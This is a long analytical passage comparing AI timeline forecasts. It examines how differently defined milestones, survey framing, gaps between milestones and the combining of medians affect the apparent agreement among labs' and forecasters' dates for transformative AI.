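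The proposed delays range from ten years to several decades, but a longer delay does not imply a later forecast. An indefinite halt, called Plan S, was also considered as an alternative to Plan A. According to passages quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, the choice between the two might depend on how long a US-China deal would last and on how hard AI is to align and control. Plan A was chosen partly out of concern that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade into another race. Two people could agree that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and still disagree about whether to delay it for ten years or indefinitely.

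The date by which a slowdown has to begin is more closely tied to arrival. It also depends on how long the preparations take and how much risk the planners accept:

latest start = date when the chance of arrival reaches the accepted level − preparation time

Suppose three planners all conclude that work on a treaty must begin by January 2028 (the numbers are invented).

| | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
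|---|---|---|---|
| Median for superintelligence | 2031 | 2036 | 2036 |
| Accepted chance of arriving too late | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| When the chance of arrival reaches that level | January 2029 | January 2032 | January 2029 |
| Preparation time | 1 year | 4 years | 1 year |
| Latest start | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2028 |

Planner B expects superintelligence five years later than Planner A but thinks a treaty takes much longer to prepare. Planner C has the same forecast as Planner B and expects quick preparations, but accepts only a quarter of the risk. All three set the same deadline, so publishing only the deadline would hide these differences.

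People can disagree about when to start work because they disagree about how long preparation will take. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare. To have a system working by the start of 2029, engineers would need to begin between January 2027 and January 2028. Someone who thought the same equipment would take four years would have wanted them to begin in January 2025, even with the same forecast for when superintelligence will arrive.

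## How far apart the milestones are when the same people date them

Putting the plans' dates on one scale requires an estimate of the time between milestones, such as SAR and TED-AI. Subtracting one group's date from another's can give absurd results. Forecasters in a 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In spring 2026, a panel of AI experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms about nine out of ten professionals at nine-tenths of their non-physical work. The second median is twenty years later, even though its milestone is easier in most respects.

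When two groups date differently defined milestones, the gap between their dates reflects both the definitions and the groups' disagreement about AI. For example, Epoch AI reviewed older forecasts and found that the judgment-based ones had medians from 2039 to 2060. It cautions that these forecasts are for slightly different things, so readers can't tell from the medians how much of the 21-year spread comes from the definitions.

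When the same people date both milestones, their general optimism or pessimism about AI affects both dates, so the gap between the dates mostly reflects the definitions. A survey can get nearly the same benefit by asking randomly assigned groups of respondents about different milestones. With either method, a question's wording can still shift the answers by decades.

### The AI Impacts survey

The best-known pair of dates comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers invited people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those reached. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The survey's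 median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Two of the questions were about machines outperforming people at everything:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do any task to a higher standard than people and at lower cost.
- Full automation of labour is possible once developers could build machines that beat people on quality and cost in every occupation.

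Respondents were told in the definitions to think about what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants answered the question about HLMI (1,714 answers) and others answered the one about full automation (774 answers). The gap is therefore between random groups from one population, not between two answers from the same person.

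The medians were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, 69 years apart, but the gap is very different at other percentiles. The table's 20% and 80% dates come from a reanalysis using the original method in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

| Chance of arrival | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
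| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

### How much of the 69 years is framing

The 69 years are hard to interpret as a wait between two events. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should already be able to do every occupation. Taken literally, full automation should be possible no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what caused it, but they suggest several possibilities:

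- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The question about full automation followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem further away.
- People may have had physical work in mind when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks.
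- They may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction.

The third possibility would mean that respondents were dating a harder milestone, while the others would mean that their answers reflected something besides the milestone's difficulty.

The form of the question also had a large effect. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities of HLMI, the median forecast was 17 years away, or about 2040. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed years, it was 34 years away, or about 2057. The milestone was the same, so the 17-year difference is entirely due to framing.

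The gap has also varied between surveys. In the first survey, in 2016, a subset of participants were asked what *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) calls a "logically similar question" about full automation. Their median was 122 years away, or 2138, compared with 2061 for HLMI. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Neither definition changed between 2022 and 2023, so the 35-year drop in fourteen months more likely reflects how people react to the questions than new knowledge about tasks and occupations.

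The gap also appears in the answers before any curve-fitting. Among people who gave the year for a 50% chance, Adamczewski found medians of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. One large group of respondents gave full automation almost no chance by 2100, while another considered it nearly certain by then. Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions, which gives a median of 2073 under his preferred method. Combining them makes sense if both questions are about the same event, and it corrects for news coverage, which has reported the HLMI date far more often than the later one.

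*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but makes it look more natural than it is by defining HLMI as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. That definition comes from an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), whose median was around 2040 to 2050. AI that does most professions as well as a typical person is much easier to build than AI that does every task better and more cheaply than anyone. If the 2023 survey had used the older definition, a long gap before full automation would have been unsurprising.

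One of the survey's questions measures the gap better because it is about the wait itself. Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the probability of AI "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty. The medians from 282 answers were 10% and 60%, barely changed from 2016. A lognormal curve through those two points gives a median wait of about 19 years. Lifland's median wait for superintelligence was under three years, even starting from an AC, which is an easier milestone than HLMI.

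All of these figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the same researchers gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) discusses a breakthrough less than three years later, when an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. AI Impacts has run another round since the 2023 survey. When a forum user asked about newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". In January 2026 the newest survey post on the AI Impacts blog was still an October 2025 explanation of the survey's methods.

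### Metaculus's weaker and stronger questions

Metaculus has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. In both cases a single system has to pass every test:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
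| Knowledge and reasoning | A test of common-sense language understanding and the mathematics section of the SAT | Questions from many fields of expertise, and interview-level programming problems |
| Other skills | Learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Assembling a complex model car with robotic hands |

Hadshar reports in a post with the Forecasting Research Institute that the medians in October 2022 were 2028 for the weaker question and 2040 for the stronger one. By February 2026 they were February 2028 and July 2033, according to the newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). Neither question had resolved by then. The median for the weaker question had hardly moved in more than three years, while the gap between the two had shrunk from about 12 years to about five and a half.

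Most of the change in the stronger question came early. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) notes that the median fell from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 by June 2025. Forecasters may have come to expect much faster progress after weakly general AI. Another possible explanation is that the weaker question's date partly reflects how long it will take anyone to attempt its tests. The exam-style parts are easy for current models, but somebody also has to train one system to play an old video game under the right conditions and put it through the right kind of Turing test, which companies have little reason to do.

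The gap is also a poor guide to the time between milestones in AI transition plans. The stronger question requires dexterous robots, which TED-AI does not, but the question's intellectual standards are far lower than TED-AI's. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so the two medians come from overlapping groups rather than the same people.

### Panels that date several milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Afterwards, 78 of the superforecasters answered a survey about both AGI and transformative AI. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. It defined transformative AI by a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The superforecasters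 gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and transformative AI a 3.8% chance. The experts gave 25% and 16%.

Here the same people thought one milestone was more than three times as likely as the other by the same year, even though either could be called AGI in a headline. But their answers were not fully consistent. In Hadshar's survey, the superforecasters' median chance of the same jump in output by 2100 was 3%, lower than the 3.8% they gave for 2070. The experts' figure fell from 16% for 2070 to 10% for 2100. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, so at least some of the differences between such answers come from wording.

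The institute now runs a standing panel and surveyed it between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians for two milestones from the same panel:

| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
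| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists, so its date includes any time the panel takes to be convinced. The skill requirement is lower than TED-AI's, because the 90th-percentile professional is not a top expert.

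On a like-for-like basis, the experts' gap is longer than twenty years, because their 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. For someone with exactly those views, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional dates were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. Since 62.5% is halfway between those chances, the matching date is about 2057, which makes the gap about 27 years.

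The date for the software milestone is probably much too late. The best measured time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. Wiblin puts the recent doubling time at four months for tasks that models complete half the time. If the 80% horizon grew as fast, it would reach eight hours around October 2026, though METR has too few long tasks to measure that well. Even if the software milestone arrives early, a panellist could keep 2050 for AGI and conclude that the gap between the two is longer than it seemed.

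### Cotra's six milestones

Asking about AI's general ability is one approach. Ajeya Cotra instead asks what would happen to an industry if its people disappeared. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, which she published in early 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she defines three levels:

- **Adequacy** is when AI can make at least some progress without any people. Farming has never got this far, because tractors and combine harvesters would simply stand in the fields if nobody operated them.
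- **Parity** is when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people would.
- **Supremacy** is when removing the people would speed progress up. Chess is already like this, since a human partner can only get in a strong program's way.

The two losses at parity don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Removing modern machinery would probably cut crop yields by well over 90%, but removing the farmers would cut them by 100%. For the same reason, people may still add a lot at parity. An AI industry that dismissed its human workers would lose output, though less than if it gave up its AI.

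Cotra applies the three levels to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. Greenblatt reports her medians for the two parity milestones as early 2030 and mid-2032. The other dates in the table follow from the rough intervals in her post.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | About early 2028 | Between early 2031 and mid-2032 |
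| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | By about early 2031 | After mid-2032 |

Cotra wouldn't have been "totally shocked" to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy when she wrote. Adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to AI that could only just manage it. She expected parity to bring the equivalent of millions of researchers, which is why she expected supremacy within a year of it. The resulting AI would learn new skills from much less data, including the skills needed to run factories and mines. Her production dates depend on this argument, so someone who expects robots and factories to take longer could reject them and still accept her research dates.

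She warns that changing the definition can double or triple the median time to arrival for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Her own dates fit this pattern, with research adequacy about two years away from early 2026, research parity four and production parity more than six.

Research parity is the closest of her milestones to a SAR. Both involve a choice between AI without people and people without modern AI. But parity compares the AI with a company's own staff, while a SAR has to compete with the best researchers in the world, so research parity should arrive somewhat earlier.

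### Greenblatt's dates

Ryan Greenblatt adopted Cotra's parity tests in spring 2026 and added two of the AI Futures Project's milestones, so his forecast connects the two sets of terms. In his post for Redwood Research, he changed the production milestone to include winning wars as well as maintaining and improving the AI industry. His medians were:

| Milestone | Median |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Somewhat before mid-2030 |
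| AI research parity | Early 2031 |
| TED-AI | About mid-2034 |
| Parity across the AI industry and in war | Late 2034 |

The first date comes from a comment Greenblatt made on Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update. He wrote that his dates for AC and TED-AI were both close to Lifland's, but earlier for AC and later for TED-AI. Lifland's AC median at the time was mid-2030. Greenblatt was correcting an earlier comment, in which he had placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, and he added that his views were not very stable.

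Greenblatt puts AC a little over half a year before research parity. Coding usually comes first in such forecasts because it is only one part of AI research. Wiblin points out that it is also a shrinking part of employees' work as AI takes it over, and that messy, long-running research tasks could lag behind software engineering by many years, much longer than Greenblatt's gap. One reader of the Redwood Research post thought AC should come after research parity.

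He expects parity across the AI industry slightly after TED-AI, even though "parity" sounds weaker than "dominating". TED-AI covers only cognitive work, whereas the industry milestone requires AI to run mines, building sites and factories by itself, and a system could reach TED-AI without the machines to do that.

Greenblatt's TED-AI is stricter than the AI Futures Project's written test because it must also beat human experts in every reasonably important field of research and development that people can do remotely. His research parity is easier to reach than full automation, which he defines as the point at which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. He gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation about 26%. His probability for parity then rises by roughly nine points a year, reaching 50% in early 2031, so the four-point gap between them corresponds to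 about five months.

### Why medians don't add up

For any single course of events, the conversion is simple:

date of later milestone = date of earlier milestone + gap

If research parity arrives in March 2030 and TED-AI follows 18 months later, TED-AI arrives in September 2031. Medians don't always add up this way. Suppose the first milestone will take 1, 2 or 10 years and the gap will be 0.5, 1 or 8 years, all equally likely (the numbers are invented). The median for the first milestone is 2 years and the median gap is 1 year, which add up to 3 years. The table gives the total for each combination.

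| | Gap of 0.5 years | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First milestone in 1 year | 1.5 | 2 | 9 |
| First milestone in 2 years | 2.5 | 3 | 10 |
| First milestone in 10 years | 10.5 | 11 | 18 |

If the two steps are independent, all nine totals are equally likely. In order, they are 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 9, 10, 10.5, 11 and 18 years. The median is 9 years, three times the sum of the two steps' medians. It is this high because the total is short only if both steps avoid their long delay. Each has a two-thirds chance of avoiding it, so the chance that both do is four-ninths, or 44%.

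If the two rise together, a fast first step always comes with a short gap and a slow one with a long gap, so only the totals on the diagonal (1.5, 3 and 18 years) can occur. Their median is 3 years, which equals the sum of the medians. Unlike medians, averages add up in both cases, to 7.5 years.

Real forecasts probably fall between these two cases. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt's medians for research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the wait between them is only about 1.75 years. He attributes the difference to each step having some chance of taking very long, as in the example. He also thinks that early parity and a short wait go together, so he would expect a shorter wait if parity came in 2028. The 1.75-year figure assumes that parity arrives before 2035, which excludes some of the slowest cases and lowers the median.

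Adding 3.5 years to Greenblatt's median for parity gives his median for TED-AI, mid-2034. Adding 1.75 years instead would give late 2032, which is too early. But if a company actually reached parity in mid-2028, adding 3.5 years would give too late a date, because Greenblatt would then expect TED-AI less than 1.75 years later, before about spring 2030.

A gap may also change when the forecaster updates their dates. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's gaps between AC and TED-AI stayed nearly the same between January and August 2026, but Metaculus's gap halved in a little over three years. The safest gap for converting a date is therefore one from the same forecaster and the same update.

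### The gaps side by side

When a plan dates only one milestone, the reader has to borrow the gap to the other from another forecaster, and the choice makes a large difference. The estimates that best match the gap between a SAR and TED-AI are Kokotajlo's couple of months and Greenblatt's three and a half years from research parity. People who expect the early milestones soon also tend to expect short gaps, so borrowing a gap from a forecaster with very different dates could produce a combination that neither person believes. A range of gaps is better than a single one. The longest gaps in the table are of little use for a SAR and TED-AI, because the AI Impacts figure results mostly from the questions and the panel's first milestone is far below a SAR.

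| Source | Date of forecast | Milestones | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | HLMI to full automation of labour | 69 years |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | HLMI to AI vastly better at all professions | Asked directly: 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | Weakly general AI to general AI | About 12 years |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Weakly general AI to general AI | About 5.5 years |
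| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks to AGI | 20 years, or about 27 without assuming AGI by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks to AGI | 19 years, assuming AGI by 2100 |
| Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI to full AGI | 3 to 6 years, stated as a wait |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | Research parity to production parity | About 2.5 years |
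| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | AC to research parity | A little over half a year |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Research parity to TED-AI | About 3.5 years; median wait about 1.75 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Research parity to parity across the AI industry and in war | A little under 4 years |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AC to TED-AI | Just over 1 year |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | SAR to TED-AI | About two months at most |
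| Lifland | August 2026 | AC to TED-AI | About 3 years |

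## The plans' dates compared on a common scale

A reader who assumes a length of time between SAR and TED-AI can convert Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027", the AI Futures Project's 2027 and OpenAI's March 2028 into dates for TED-AI and check whether they still agree.

A chart in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* skips this step and plots forecasts from 15 people and groups under a single definition: AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The chart's creator admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. Using one definition does little harm to the chart's purpose, which is to show how each forecaster's views changed, because most people keep roughly the same definition from one forecast to the next. It is riskier for comparing forecasters, since someone who uses a stricter definition will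 look more sceptical than they are.

### The dates as the plans give them

The table lists the main statements in rough order of publication. The date is blank where the wording supports none.

| Plan or speaker | Published | Milestone | Kind of date | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2023 | Superintelligence | Possibility | By the end of 2029 | Above TED-AI |
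| Altman, *The Intelligence Age* | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibility | By some date between March 2030 and June 2038 | Probably above TED-AI |
| *A Narrow Path* | October 2024 | AI more intelligent than people | Length of a ban | Possible by October 2044 | TED-AI or above |
| Anthropic, web post | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Forecast | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Above SAR, no higher than TED-AI |
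| Aguirre | March 2025 | Full AGI | Other people's forecast | About March 2030 | About TED-AI |
| Google DeepMind's safety plan | April 2025 | Exceptional AGI | Planning assumption | Plausible by 2030 | Somewhat below TED-AI |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | SAR | Scenario date | September 2027 | SAR |
| OpenAI, livestream | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Target | March 2028 | Above AC, no higher than SAR |
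| MIRI's treaty | 2025 | Superintelligence | Length of a halt | | Above TED-AI |
| Altman, *Ten years* | December 2025 | Superintelligence | Forecast | Median roughly 2028 to 2031 | Probably above TED-AI |
| Legg | December 2025 | Full AGI | Forecast | End of 2030 to end of 2033 | About TED-AI |
| Amodei, interview | Early 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | Forecast | Early 2028 to early 2029 | About TED-AI |
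| AI Futures Project, Plan A | 2026 | Superintelligence | Scenario date | 2040, or 2030 if nobody intervenes | Above TED-AI |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Forecast | October 2028 to October 2029 | About TED-AI |
| AI Futures Project, update | November 2026 | SAR and TED-AI | Forecast | SAR in 2027; TED-AI 35–65% before 2028 | Both |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Forecast | By 2030 | Probably above TED-AI |
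| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Forecast | Second half of 2027 | Below TED-AI |

Some of these dates can't be put on a common scale. OpenAI's 2023 statement, Altman's 2024 essay, Google DeepMind's plan and *A Narrow Path* give no central estimates to convert. Scenario dates can't be put on the scale either. Legg's minimal AGI could come before or after a SAR, so a gap measured from a SAR can't be used to convert its date.

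### Converting OpenAI's target

Suppose OpenAI meets its target exactly and the system is a SAR. Then:

TED-AI date = March 2028 + gap

TED-AI arrives in September 2028 with a gap of six months, in March 2031 with a gap of three years, and in March 2038 with a gap of ten years. The six-month gap is a little longer than Kokotajlo's two months or less, and the three-year gap is a little shorter than Greenblatt's three and a half years. The ten-year gap represents the view that obstacles outside AI research would delay progress for a long time.

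Each gap can be added to a median date here because the gap is a fixed number. Moving every possible arrival date three years later also moves the median three years later. If the gaps were uncertain, adding their medians usually wouldn't give the correct median date.

If the system falls short of a SAR, there is a further wait:

TED-AI date = March 2028 + time to reach SAR + gap

Kokotajlo's August medians for AC and SAR were about 13 months apart. OpenAI seems to describe something better than an AC, so a year is a cautious allowance.

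| Time from OpenAI's system to a SAR | Gap of 6 months | Gap of 3 years | Gap of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | September 2028 | March 2031 | March 2038 |
| 6 months | March 2029 | September 2031 | September 2038 |
| 1 year | September 2029 | March 2032 | March 2039 |

Uncertainty about OpenAI's system moves the date by up to a year, while the choice of gap moves it by nine and a half.

### All the usable dates converted

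The AI Futures Project's SAR forecast converts the same way as OpenAI's target. Anthropic's powerful AI is somewhere between SAR and TED-AI, so converting its date means adding anywhere from none to all of the gap between them. Forecasts for TED-AI, or something close to it, need no conversion. Superintelligence comes after TED-AI, so Altman's and Patel's dates for it give only a latest date for TED-AI.

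| Statement | Gap of 6 months | Gap of 3 years | Gap of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, SAR forecast | By mid-2028 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2037 |
| OpenAI's target, if the system is a SAR | September 2028 | March 2031 | March 2038 |
| Anthropic's web post | Late 2026 to late 2027 | Late 2026 to early 2030 | Late 2026 to early 2037 |
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI forecast | Around the end of 2027 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
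| Amodei | Early 2028 to early 2029 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hassabis | October 2028 to October 2029 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Aguirre, citing Metaculus | About March 2030 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Legg, full AGI | End of 2030 to end of 2033 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Altman, December 2025 | No later than 2028 to 2031 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Patel | No later than 2030 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

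Converting the dates to a common scale does not bring the plans closer together. The spreads given here use the middle of each range and the AI Futures Project's SAR forecast, and leave out the latest dates and Anthropic's web post, which can be read two ways. The stated dates run from the end of 2027 to mid-2032, a spread of four and a half years. After conversion, the spread is about four years with either of the shorter gaps, but about nine and a half with the longest.

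The length of the gap affects the order more. A six-month gap leaves it almost unchanged, with the AI Futures Project first and Legg last. With a three-year gap, the AI Futures Project and OpenAI fall behind Amodei, Hassabis and the Metaculus forecast. With a ten-year gap, they also fall behind Legg, so the forecasters with the earliest date for automated research appear to be among the most cautious about when TED-AI will arrive.

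That would misdescribe the AI Futures Project, because the group has its own date for TED-AI, around the end of 2027. The first row applies to a reader who accepts the group's SAR date but expects a longer gap.

### Gaps that contradict the forecasts

Many of the forecasts are incompatible with a long gap between a SAR and TED-AI. The SAR should come first, since TED-AI has to beat experts at AI research too, and nobody had reported a SAR by early December 2026. The latest date in Hassabis's range is 34 months after that, so his forecast leaves room for a gap of less than three years. The latest date in Amodei's range leaves a little over two years, the Metaculus date a little over three, and Legg's latest date about seven.

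None of these forecasts is compatible with a ten-year gap, which would put TED-AI in December 2036 at the earliest. Anyone who expects a gap that long has to reject the unchanged dates in the last column. Even the three-year gap conflicts with Hassabis's and Amodei's forecasts. Both dated something close to TED-AI, so they implicitly took a position on the gap, though neither gave a number for it.

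### Differences that conversion leaves in place

A gap corrects only for differences in the milestone, not for differences in the kind of date, the time of writing or the assumed policy. The entries in each pair in this table differ mainly in one respect, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how large an effect that difference can have.

| Cause | Pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Legg's minimal AGI and full AGI | 3 to 6 years |
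| Kind of date | SC in the *AI 2027* story and Kokotajlo's median for SC at publication | A little over 1 year |
| Time of writing | Kokotajlo's AC median in January and in April 2026 | About 1.5 years |
| Assumed slowdown | Superintelligence in Plan A with and without the agreement | 10 years |

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* explains why a story's dates tend to be early. The scenario's writers repeatedly imagined the most plausible next step. Each step may be reasonable, but a long chain of them leaves out delays that are individually unlikely. For example, if each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of a serious delay, there is a 65% chance of at least one.

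*AI 2027* also shows how to update a scenario date. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found progress at about 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, the story's step from full coding automation to superintelligence would start later, in late 2027, and take about a year and a half instead of one year, ending in mid-2029. In July 2026 they revised the pace to about 75%. Counting from the story's publication in April 2025, that would put the step between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

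No such rule exists for updating old forecasts. According to FutureSearch, most of the forecasters in its chart moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several, including Amodei, then moved them later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, so a reader who assumed in early 2026 that the latest trend would continue would have adjusted a 2025 forecast in the wrong direction. It is safer to replace an old date with a newer one from the same person, such as by using the date from Amodei's interview instead of the one in Anthropic's web post.

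Correcting the dates for a possible slowdown would require each forecaster's odds of one, which most plans don't give. The AI Futures Project's dates don't factor in the chance of a slowdown, but Hassabis's and Amodei's may. If so, their dates without a slowdown would be earlier and closer to the project's.

### Which agreements survive

Amodei's and Hassabis's dates agree most clearly. Their ranges overlap from October 2028 to early 2029, and both mean something close to TED-AI, so the overlap doesn't depend on any conversion. Both could still be wrong, and someone who expects a gap of three years or more should think they are.

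The AI Futures Project's date (the end of 2027) and OpenAI's (March 2028) also stay close together whichever gap one chooses. The conversion adds the same number of years to both, so they remain three months apart. But this agreement is weaker, because OpenAI's date is a target and its system may fall short of a SAR.

The dates do not support the claim that the plans expect TED-AI "by 2030". With a six-month gap, every central date except Legg's and Metaculus's falls before 2030. With a three-year gap, the AI Futures Project's SAR forecast gives a TED-AI date no later than the end of 2030, and OpenAI's target gives March 2031.

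The dates in every column are before 2040, even if OpenAI's system needs another year to become a SAR. This is partly because the longest gap is ten years. With a gap of fifteen, at least one date would fall in 2040 or later. The comparison also covers only plans with usable dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 for a milestone that is easier than TED-AI in most respects.

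Some disagreements also remain. Legg's earliest date for full AGI is more than a year after Hassabis's latest date, whichever gap is chosen.

### The case for a short gap

Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because each improvement would make the AI researchers better at finding the next one. If the gap is only a few months, readers can ignore the columns for longer gaps and treat SAR and TED-AI as one milestone with little loss of accuracy.

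The AI Futures Project's November forecasts imply a similar view. For example, a forecaster might give SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 45% chance (the numbers are invented, but they fit the group's statements). In three-quarters of the cases where SAR arrives by the end of 2027, TED-AI would follow before that deadline too.

The main evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz, another of METR's central conclusions is that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is useful evidence about the next few steps but weaker evidence about what happens after a SAR, because a shortage of computing power might become serious only when a company has far more AI researchers than it can run experiments for.

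Supporters of a short gap can also point to recent forecasting errors. Todd found that almost everyone except company leaders had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. In March 2025 he had argued that four methods of improving AI would keep working through 2028. So far they have, but his figures for the end of 2026 were still too low. These errors are a reason to distrust claims that progress is about to stall, but they concern the speed of progress towards a SAR and don't rule out slow progress in other fields later.

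Someone can expect a short gap without expecting an early SAR. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is less sure about the gap. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he writes that he doesn't know how fast AI will improve itself and doesn't think anyone else does either. Nobody has observed research in which talent is abundant and computing power is scarce. He thinks self-improvement could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute" or "go vertical".

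### The case for a long gap

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years, or about 2045, for the full automation of remote work. He gave this milestone, which is close to TED-AI, about a 30% chance of arriving within ten years.

He began with revenue, estimating that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year for work they can do remotely, so AI that did all of it might earn about that much. If the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA kept growing at its average rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, in 2032 or 2033. But Erdil expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

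The result depends on whose revenue is extrapolated. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 projection of AI companies' revenue reaches $20 trillion in late 2030. Switching between the two trends changes the date by about two years, so most of Erdil's twenty years come from the slowdown he expected rather than from the trend.

His second argument was about computing power. He wrote that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that human brains do well. To replace all remote workers, AI might at first need at least as much computing power as their brains use. He estimated that in 20 years, spending about $10 trillion a year could buy roughly ten times the computing power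 of all human brains.

Erdil also doubted that AI could speed up its own development much through better software alone. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without the world's computing power more than doubling. He argued that researchers need computing power and data for experiments, and that many of the best ideas work only at large scale, so testing them takes a lot of computing power. He called his arguments on this point "not very strong".

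He did not predict a long gap between SAR and TED-AI, though. He thought automating AI research would not be much easier than automating remote work in general, because both are full of messy details that benchmarks leave out. If so, the two milestones would arrive late and close together. A SAR in 2027 would refute this part of his case, and someone who still expected a long gap would have to rely on his points about computing power and data.

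Events in 2026 count somewhat against his view. METR's finding and the lack of large effects on employment suggest that AI is changing AI research well before most other office work. But the evidence is mixed, as Naam reports that between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted. Wiblin calls the difference between clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

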